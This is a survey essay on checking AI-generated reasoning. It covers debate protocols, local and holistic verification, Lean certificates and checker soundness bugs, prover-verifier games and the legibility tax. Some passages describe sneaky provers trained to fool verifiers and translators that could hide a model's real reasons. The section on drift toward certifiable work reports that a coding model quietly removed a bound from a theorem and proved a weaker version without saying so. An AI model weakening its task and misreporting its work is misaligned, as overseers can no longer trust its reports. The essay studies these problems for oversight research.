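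The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments to be *stable*. Suppose each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is then at most ρ × ε, however the mistakes are correlated. An argument that needs all of its 40 steps has a ρ of 40. If each step is misjudged 1 time in 40 and no two steps are ever misjudged together, exactly one step is wrong every time, so the argument always fails.

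A conclusion based on many separate pieces of evidence is more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. If 40 of 60 studies are favourable, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Each favourable study would then have a 1-in-4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 6,000 studies.

### What the guarantees cover

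Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about a prover's average reward in a debate with *d* rounds of splitting, one for honest provers and one against dishonest provers.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover can win. If the prover knows the answer to every sub-claim and the argument is ρ-stable, then on nearly all questions the prover can earn an average of at least

1 / ρ^(*d* + 1)

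against any estimator, however powerful.

*Soundness* means that a dishonest prover cannot do as well. For every prover there is an estimator, not too much larger than the prover, that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(*d* + 1) + η

where η is a margin that can be made smaller by using a larger estimator. This holds even if the argument is unstable or the sub-claims are too hard for either side. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly.

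The difference in reward can be small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, so η has to be much smaller than that. The estimator's size grows with 1/η² and increases more than eightfold with each additional sub-claim per round, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. Training would need about 4⁵ (roughly 1,000) debates to provide a useful signal. With ten sub-claims per round and an opponent that can only guess where the error is, ordinary debate would need about 100,000.

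The guarantees also leave several gaps:

- They hold on average over many questions, and a single verdict can still be wrong.
- The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to find it. The procedure in the proof needs access to the correct answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way.
- The protocol may reject a correct argument if the prover has no stable version of it. This is a serious loss in mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest.
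- The theory treats human judgment in the last round as correct. If people make systematic mistakes there, debate will reward answers that match those mistakes.

An earlier preprint also had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

Beth Barnes, who had helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but wrote that it should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments, and Barnes did not think the paper's protocol managed it for the original examples.

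This objection seems right for long arguments in which every step is necessary, since the stability condition excludes them. How much it matters depends on how often an honest system can find a more stable argument. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Experiments have not settled this question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which debate helped judges answer standard sets of questions more accurately. But Irving replied to Barnes that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which the judge must decide whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a particular earlier result, but only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different valid proof, so the judge could not find the answer by checking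 that each step is correct.

Even an honest debater can cause harm that the judge's verdict does not reflect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can follow the rules and still disclose information through the transcript that it should have withheld.

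## Which errors pass every local check?

An obfuscated argument contains a false step that nobody can find, but other arguments go wrong without a false step. The induction behind local checking guarantees only that the written conclusion follows from the written starting facts. If the text answers the wrong question or leaves out a fact that matters, the answer can be useless even though every step passes. This is the best reason to have someone read the whole trajectory alongside the original task, and it applies even to proofs that a computer has checked.

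### Errors that no single step contains

The generator may misread the problem. Suppose the task is to find when the tank is half full, but step 1 gives the goal as finding when it is full. The remaining steps follow correctly from that goal and give 30 minutes, which is twice the right answer.

A word may change its meaning between steps. For example, an early step shows that a bridge is safe for "heavy vehicles", defined as lorries of up to 20 tonnes. Two hundred steps later, another step calls a 60-tonne crane a heavy vehicle and concludes that it may cross. A checker that sees both premises but not the definition will pass the conclusion.

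A lemma may depend on an assumption it doesn't state. One section of a proof begins "from here on, *x* is positive" and shows that √(*x*²) = *x*. A later section applies this to *x* = −3 and gets −3 instead of 3. The reviewer of the earlier section sees the assumption and rightly accepts the lemma. The reviewer of the later section sees only the lemma's wording, which seems to allow any *x*.

A trajectory may also leave out a case or a contrary fact. A proof about all whole numbers might cover the positive and negative ones but omit zero. A report might recommend a supplier because nine deliveries came on time, without mentioning a tenth that never arrived. Unlike a strict proof, most practical reasoning only makes a conclusion likely, so one more true fact can overturn it.

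Small approximation errors can compound. If each of 100 steps replaces a value with one that is 1 percent larger, a checker may accept every replacement as "approximately equal", even though the last value is about 2.7 times the first (1.01¹⁰⁰).

The same thing can happen with an agent's actions. An agent allowed to grant refunds of up to €100 can pay one customer €5,000 in 50 refunds, and each refund will pass its check.

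A local checker can catch some of these errors if each step includes more information. Each refund could include the customer's running total, each approximation the accumulated error, and each lemma all its assumptions. This makes every step longer, much as some claims about networks need longer labels. The added information does not help with the missing delivery, because nothing in the text refers to that delivery.

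### What the written steps cannot show

Saldivar and Slivinski state this limit as a proposition about Theoria, their system that rewrites a solution as a series of justified changes. If an error changes none of the written states, and every justification still covers its step, no verifier that sees only the written steps can detect it. Their examples are a first state that misreads the problem and a term whose meaning shifts gradually. They call these errors of interpretation, as opposed to errors of derivation.

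They also split the chance of missing an error into two parts:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, if exposed)

An error is *exposed* if the written steps contain something that a correct judge would reject. Suppose 10 percent of errors are not exposed and the judge misses 5 percent of the rest. The judge then misses 14.5 percent of all errors (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). A perfect judge would still miss 10 percent, so beyond a certain point, changing what the judge sees helps more than improving the judge.

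The proposition applies to holistic judgment too. Someone who reads all the written steps but not the original problem cannot tell that the first step misstates the problem. Shifts in a term's meaning are a less convincing example, because a reader who compares distant uses of the term may notice a change that no single step shows.

### A reader for the complete proof

Some recent systems use both kinds of review. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that uses many AI agents to write long proofs. The system divides a proof into sections and records which earlier sections each one may use. A local reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the sections it relies on. If the reviewer finds a defect, the system rewrites only that section.

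Once the sections are complete, a global verifier reads the whole proof with the original problem and the section reviews. It looks for:

- a result that a later section uses under the wrong assumptions
- notation or definitions that drift between sections
- a missing case
- a conclusion that does not match the original problem
- a claim that a section review attacked or accepted only conditionally, but that the full proof treats as settled

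The system runs 16 independent reviews and merges them in stages. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviews were favourable. The final review identifies the section at fault, or both sections if one misuses the other. The system then revises the proof or looks for a new strategy.

On 300 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, the system with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 54.0 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the model alone. This comparison covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the global verifier contributed. Another result suggests that the verifier misses errors. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a proof from this system and one from the same system running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Using the first system's own verifier gave 64.7 percent correct, while using eight fresh critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash gave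 71.0 percent.

Reading the whole text can also confirm a claim that local checks wrongly reject. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks chatbot answers against source documents, first in short chunks and then as a whole. In one example, an answer said that verified new users could extend a free trial once, by seven days. The support was spread over three sentences, and no chunk contained all of them, so only the full reading confirmed the answer. In the paper's tests, checking individual claims locally produced most of the improvement, and the full reading helped only on some datasets.

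### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proofs remove errors of derivation, but someone still has to translate the problem into a formal statement, and that translation can be wrong. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 4 − 12 and division by 0 as 0. If the tank gained 4 litres a minute and lost 12, it would never fill. But if the formal statement gave the time as 240 / (4 − 12), there would be a valid proof that the tank fills in 0 minutes.

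Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mistakes in 13 versions of five sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs reported 4,833 possible faults and produced a machine-checkable demonstration, such as a counterexample, for 398 of them. Many problems appear in several versions, so these figures are not an error rate. The table lists some of the faults they describe.

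| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | "All positive integers" becomes all natural numbers, which include 0 | The statement may become false |
| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and for when the two sides are equal, but the statement has only the inequality | The task becomes easier |
| Contradictory conditions | The statement requires that no smaller period exist, but its definition makes one exist trivially | Anything follows, so the proof is trivial |
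| Error in the source | The original problem swaps two variables in its formula | A faithful translation is still wrong |

The best-documented cases involve the more than one thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean without human help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked that someone familiar with the problem check the statement before people got excited. Bloom replied the same day that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, but its proof apparently did not address the harder one, from the original 1996 paper. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the later collections.

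Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an earlier project in which an AI agent settled nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. For two others, it settled only some of the parts or only a variant.

The seventh, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density", and its wording fits three meanings. The exact density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to *N* belonging to the set approaches as *N* grows. If this share never settles on one value, mathematicians can use the highest value it keeps approaching (the upper density) or the lowest (the lower density). The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question for lower density is still open.

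Technically correct solutions can often answer the wrong question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent, which wrote its solutions in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. People could give a definite grade to 200 of the most promising solutions, and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those answered the question Erdős meant to ask. A formal check of the other 50 could have confirmed their reasoning without revealing that they didn't answer the intended question.

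Most of these misreadings happened because the agent did not know the conventions on Bloom's website and chose a different, valid meaning for a technical term. Others came from mistakes on the website or in Erdős's own papers. For problem 75, the website copied the paper accurately and the agent solved a nontrivial problem, but the paper did not state the intended question. Only outside experts noticed this.

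A surprisingly easy proof is a useful warning sign that it may solve the wrong problem. Feng and colleagues found that misread problems often had trivial solutions, and Lean users remarked on how short the proof of problem 124 was. But this sign is missing when the wrong problem is also hard, as with problem 75.

### How people audit a statement

Simple programs can look for contradictory conditions, unguarded division and statements that a specific example refutes, but they cannot check whether a statement has the intended meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use language models to look for differences in meaning, but people still have to confirm what the models report.

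Another precaution is to keep the generator from changing the statement. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Jason Rute recommends "challenge files", in which a trusted person writes the theorem and leaves the proof blank. A tool called Comparator then checks that a submission proves exactly that theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that every definition the theorem uses must also match the trusted copy, and that the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev had Aristotle complete the Lean proof for problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand.

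Checking a proof's axioms does not catch every error. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large AI-assisted project that used an automatic check for unfinished proofs and extra axioms. The researchers once turned an unproved premise into an explicit condition of a theorem. The axiom check cannot catch such a premise, because it is now part of the theorem's statement, so other checks and mathematicians have to look for it. Another change loosened the check's list of permitted axioms, and an audit found the change 14 minutes later.

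*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested several safeguards by planting errors. Its system learns a model of a game and proves claims about it. One version checked proofs with a Python program, and the other used Lean and a separate audit of the statements.

| Planted error | Caught by Python checker | Caught by Lean and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean models differ | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
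| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Statement true only because its conditions never apply | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | None | None |
| Statement about the wrong goal or model version | None | None |

Finding the errors in the last two rows requires information from outside the proof. A wrong rule can be found only by comparing the model with the real game, and a wrong goal only by knowing which goal the user meant.

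### When the checker itself is wrong

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three ways to guard against these bugs: run a second, independent checker, prove the first one correct in another theory, or keep it small enough for people to read. The second option moves part of the trust to the other theory.

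Lean has several independent checkers, including nanoda and lean4lean, but they can fail together, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 showed. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, through unrelated bugs. The proof contained a malformed expression, placed where Lean's kernel did not check and chosen so that the old nanoda would accept it. The current version of nanoda no longer had its bug. The kernel's bug also affected lean4lean, which had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design. Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes to version 4.32.2 that Comparator did not protect users either.

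OpenAI's internal models found three more ways to prove a false statement, which the developers fixed in September. The release notes for version 4.34.0 from Lean (2026) describe how other checkers fared:

| Flaw in the official checker | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The answer to "are these two terms equal?" could depend on earlier questions | nanoda caught both exploits |
| A test of whether a term is a proposition answered "no" when it should have rejected the term | nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe lean4lean does not have the flaw |
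| A memory counter could overflow | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime software were unaffected |

All three attacks need specially constructed input, so an honest user is unlikely to trigger one by accident. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, because the same proof would have to hit a flaw in each. They protect less well against a generator that searches for such a proof, especially if the checkers share code or ideas. Independent checkers are still useful, but users have to keep them up to date.

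Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a flaw in a function that extracts part of a text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older bug that let a proof-search command report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

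### How much reading a certificate saves

Someone still has to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science with Lean proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that a reader can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Certificates do not remove holistic judgment, but they can shrink it to a task that several experts can do carefully. Because the experts do not need to read the proof, later text cannot mask an error in the statement.

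This can save less work than the page count suggests, because a short statement may depend on long definitions. In Rute's discussion, Joseph Myers noted that a library of formal conjectures contained more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that Lean's main mathematical library lacked. If one of those definitions is wrong, a theorem that uses it may not mean what it appears to mean. Timothy Chow added that confirming that the Lean version has the same meaning as the original is easier for a well-known open problem, though still not easy, and that the average referee would find it very hard for a theorem from a new preprint.

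In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) tried to limit human work to checking that the formal premises and conclusion match the intended ones, while Lean checks the rest. If both checks are correct, the formal proof proves the intended theorem, even if the model's prose version contains errors. But they reported that formalization, which people partly carried out, took much longer than expected, and they told readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct until it was finished.

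The reply fails when nobody agrees on what the statement should be. Erdős sometimes phrased problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). For each unclear problem in their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom picked the question that best captured its "spirit". These choices are holistic judgments, and no proof can show that they are right. In mathematics, though, an expert can usually list the possible readings and ask for a proof of each.

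This is much harder for tasks such as writing a fair summary of a dispute or handling a customer's complaint well. A formal definition of "fair" would be as open to dispute as the summary itself, so checking the summary against it would do little to reduce the judgment needed. Rules for agents have a similar gap. A company can add a limit on total refunds after seeing the €5,000 payout, but a rule can prevent a bad result only if the company thinks of it in advance. A person reading the full record can object to a result that no rule covers.

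## What does it cost to demand checkable justifications?

Certificates are usually easy to check but may not be easy to produce. A generator that has to justify every answer may solve fewer problems, write far more text or avoid work that is hard to certify. A verifier that requires certificates also rejects sound answers that come without them. Some certificates are quickly becoming easier to produce. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. AI agents did it in 11 days in August 2026, and a second team of agents, whose work Anthropic published in November, took 29 hours.

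### Training a generator to be checkable

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained two neural networks against each other. A *prover* sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and a verifier reads the message and answers. The verifier's reward depends on being right. The prover's reward depends on getting a yes, whatever the truth, so it helps when the right answer is yes and deceives when the right answer is no. The researchers wanted a verifier with two properties:

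- *Completeness:* some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes.
- *Soundness:* no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is no.

One task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The networks developed a simple certificate without anyone designing it. The prover sent the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier looked there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

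The theory guarantees a complete and sound result only if the verifier commits to its method before the prover does and before seeing the particular question. If the prover had to commit first, the verifier could adapt to any information in the messages, so the prover would do best to send uninformative ones. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. If half the answers are yes, a verifier with no information assigns 0.5 every time, and the average penalty is 0.69. If useful messages moved that probability to 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, the average penalty would rise to 1.20. A verifier that commits first to checking coordinates removes this problem, because the prover can get a yes only by sending correct coordinates. In proof-carrying code, the recipient likewise publishes the safety policy before the producer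 looks for a proof.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. One large model played two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the *sneaky* role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing. Each round had two phases:

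1. The researchers trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier, in both roles.

In the next round, a new verifier was trained on examples that now included the latest sneaky solutions. The method needs problems with known answers, but nobody has to label individual steps.

Kirchner and colleagues define completeness more strictly than Anil and colleagues, requiring the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every solution. Soundness means the verifier rejects all incorrect solutions from any prover of the same model family. Real networks can only approximate both properties.

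The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and the sneaky solutions became subtler. When GPT-4 scored small portions of these solutions, the average score rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low. The later solutions therefore contained a detectable flaw surrounded by mostly sound text, which would help them fool a verifier that averages its scores.

The method worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

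### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

In the prover-verifier game, contractors judged helpful solutions faster and more accurately with each round, until the solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

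The model trained in the game solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two accuracies at 60 and 80 percent. At those rates, demanding checkable solutions would mean 200 fewer correct answers per 1,000 problems.

The figure comes from a single set of easy problems, so it provides little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on harder ones. Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that it is too high, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to turn the working into a readable justification.

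### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a *solver* only to be correct and then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator received the true answer and tried to argue convincingly for a different one.

They also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier has to accept every solution whose answer is correct, but the system no longer has to solve every problem. A system that solves 57 problems out of 100 and writes a justification the verifier accepts for each of the 57 would fail Kirchner and colleagues' definition but meet this one.

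The table gives the results on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained by a method like the 2024 one | 22.3% |

Using the translator lost about one correct answer in the whole test. The older method lost far more, but separating the tasks may not explain the entire difference. Kim and Lee point out that their version of the older method did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which could have lowered its accuracy.

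The models were also small and dated. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment shows that translation can preserve accuracy. Kim and Lee also observed that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

Separating the tasks creates a new problem. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its answer matches the solver's, so the explanation need not resemble how the solver found the answer. If the solver had seen the tank problem before and remembered that the answer was 30 minutes, the translator could still write a correct derivation from the net rate of 8 litres a minute.

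A verifier can accept this derivation if only the answer matters, but sometimes the model's actual reasons matter too. If a bank's model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, a translator could write a sound case for rejection based on income. Every step might pass verification, and nobody would learn that the model had used the postcode.

A translator that keeps the solver's answer has to argue for a false conclusion whenever the solver is wrong, which is also the sneaky translator's task. Kim and Lee's solver was wrong 43 percent of the time. During training, a translator never earned a positive reward for defending a wrong answer, but in real use nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

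There is still a good reason not to train the working itself to be convincing. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such training could make the model less accurate and encourage it to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, overseers can keep the solver's original text and examine it when they need to know how the model reached its answer.

### How long formal proofs are, and who writes them

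A translation into Lean has to spell out far more than an explanation for a human reader. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, while the Lean version that Anthropic released in September 2026 has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for each page of Wiles's proof. That ratio exaggerates the expansion, because the 129 pages cite a large body of earlier work that the Lean version also had to prove. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who described the task as formalizing thousands of pages of literature.

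Part of the length also comes from how machines write, since about 2.5 million of the lines are automatically generated boilerplate. According to Anthropic's technical report, the proof is not yet in a form that Lean's mathematical library would accept. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it makes the proof harder for other people to reuse.

The labour of writing machine-checked proofs has changed more than their length. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The stage rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. Human experts had already written a proof for a closely related stage in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and the model used it as a template.

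| | Related proof by people | Proof with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several months | About 96 hours |
| Total length | 5,294 lines | 7,783 lines |
| Main theorem | 2,243 lines | 4,755 lines |
| Human work | Invented the method and wrote the proof | Chose the method, guided the model and reviewed the proof |

The comparison makes the saving look larger than it was. The model adapted a technique that the people who wrote the earlier proof had to invent. Its theorem covers only programs that finish, while the earlier one also covers programs that run forever. The 96 hours are elapsed time, during which Paraskevopoulou supervised the work between other tasks and kept no detailed log of the hours spent.

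Human guidance was still important. The model's first version of the main theorem lacked a condition that the proof needed, and the model added it only after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the omission. An earlier attempt to have the model complete an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines stalled as the model kept retrying the same failed ideas.

Even so, cutting the work from months to days weakens one of the original arguments for translation validation, that every revision of a compiler would require redoing its correctness proof. If a model can redo most of that proof in a few days, proving the compiler correct becomes more practical.

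### How quickly the cost is falling

In May 2026, automatic formalization was still unreliable. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the results were full of errors. By November, an AI startup called Axiom Math had formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The proof of that theorem covers tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had fully understood it.

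*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) compares the two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which show how much the cost fell within a few months.

| | August 2026 | Repeat run, published in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text generated by the models | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
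| Human direction during the run | One researcher | None |

The time fell by a factor of nine, but much of that may come from using more agents at once. The amount of text, which is a better guide to cost, fell by a factor of three. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the text would have cost about $60,000 in August and $20,000 in the repeat run.

The repeat run also had a head start. The agents received 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 lemmas that the August run had already proved. Finding a good way to divide up a proof can be a large part of the work, so the figures do not show what proving a new theorem of similar difficulty would take.

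Local checking helped keep the cost down. In August, the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on and kept each proof in its own file. Lean could check every file separately, so many agents could work at the same time without interfering with one another. The repeat run replaced the platform with a shared database, in which agents claimed tasks and recorded finished work.

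For some new results, formalization now adds very little delay. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can focus and for how long. According to a report by the Chinese outlet DoNews, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. With so short a delay, a journal or laboratory could reasonably ask for a Lean proof before announcing a result of this kind.

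People also no longer need to know Lean to get a Lean proof, because an AI system can write the code for them (Computational Complexity, 2026). They may still need to understand Lean to tell whether the theorem means what they intended.

Fixed-rule checking can still require a lot of resources in other areas. The proof about Pythagorean triples is enormous because it has so many cases, and a model that writes Lean more fluently would not shorten it.

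### Good answers without a certificate

A strict rule would reject any answer without a certificate, however good. Theoria, for example, declined 58 correct answers to expert questions. Learned step checkers can also reject most long solutions, because their small error rates compound over many steps.

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, suggests how much mathematics a demand for checkable justifications could exclude. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, 42 percent of them with a complete Lean certificate. On that count, a rule that accepted only certified results would have kept about 156 and set aside about 216. Quanta Magazine puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third.

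By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. If all 17 were among the 216 without certificates, the rule would have stopped 17 results with known faults and 199 with none. If some of the repaired proofs had certificates, an even smaller share of the stopped results would have had known faults.

But these counts were made only four days after the release, and a result without a known fault may still be wrong. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The rule would also have required checking that the formal statements matched the original problems, and nobody had confirmed this when Leech and colleagues wrote.

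A certificate may also cover only part of a piece of work. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof for one such space. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover. A verifier could accept the disproof and treat the claim of infinitely many as unsettled.

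The harm from refusing an uncertified result depends on whether a certificate can follow later. If a Lean proof takes another day or week, refusal mainly causes a delay. For other work, nobody knows how to write the certificate. The theoretical physics result that OpenAI announced together with local smoothing had no Lean proof. Physicists, including a Nobel laureate, are reviewing it instead, 杨 reports. A rule that accepted only formal proofs would exclude that result as long as the physics lacks a formal version, even if the argument is correct.

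### Whether work drifts toward what is easy to certify

If only certified work counts, generators and their users have an incentive to choose work that is easy to certify. There is good evidence that this happens within a single task. In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20 percent. Training new verifiers on the resulting solutions generally delayed this drop.

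A proof assistant is much harder to fool with a bad argument, but a generator can still make its task easier by changing the theorem. This happened in Paraskevopoulou's project, which originally aimed to show, among other things, that if a program runs forever, the compiled version does too. The usual proof counts the steps each version takes and fails if the compiled version can take fewer. In this project, one simple operation took three steps in the original and two after compilation.

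When the model ran into this difficulty, it removed the bound on the number of steps from the theorem without reporting the change, and proved the weaker version. The change was discovered only during work on a later theorem. The model also tended to work on easy cases and put off hard ones.

Evidence that whole fields drift in this way is much weaker. In mathematics, Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21 percent, involved counterexamples. This counts against a strong preference for counterexamples, which AI systems might favour because a single example is often easier to check than a general proof. But the figure reflects what the model could solve from a list of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave it, so it does not show whether researchers have stopped working on questions that are hard to formalize.

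The SAT Competition shows how such pressure could arise. It sets stricter award conditions for solvers without certificates, which gives developers a reason to avoid techniques whose results are hard to certify, even fast ones. There appears to be no study of how many developers have done this, or of whether AI developers move effort away from tasks without certificates. Such a study would have to compare the mix of work before and after a certificate requirement, and account for AI systems improving faster at some kinds of work than at others.

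### What expert reading costs

The usual alternative to a certificate is expert review, which also takes a lot of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians received the result, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). OpenAI says that the outside mathematicians who checked the proof also wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and its significance.

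Neither source gives the number of hours this took, so it can't be compared exactly with formalization. As a rough estimate, if one expert spent a week on each of the 372 problems in the October release, the reading would take more than seven years of expert time. With nine readers per problem, it would take 64 years. Finding the solutions is much cheaper. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at about $2,000, excluding the cost of preparing the manuscripts and Lean proofs.

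Expert reading can also be slow and still miss errors. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument had problems, eventually grew to more than 500 pages, and was not formally verified until November 2026. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

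Experts do catch serious mistakes, though. Later scrutiny exposed an error in the first version of Wiles's proof, from 1993 (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). Wiles needed the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to complete the proof.

Experts also provide understanding that a certificate does not. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses one of OpenAI's ten August results from a specialist's point of view. The result's manuscript explains routine material at length but introduces its most important idea deep in the paper, without indicating that it matters. The accompanying Lean proof does not help the specialist understand why the result is true.

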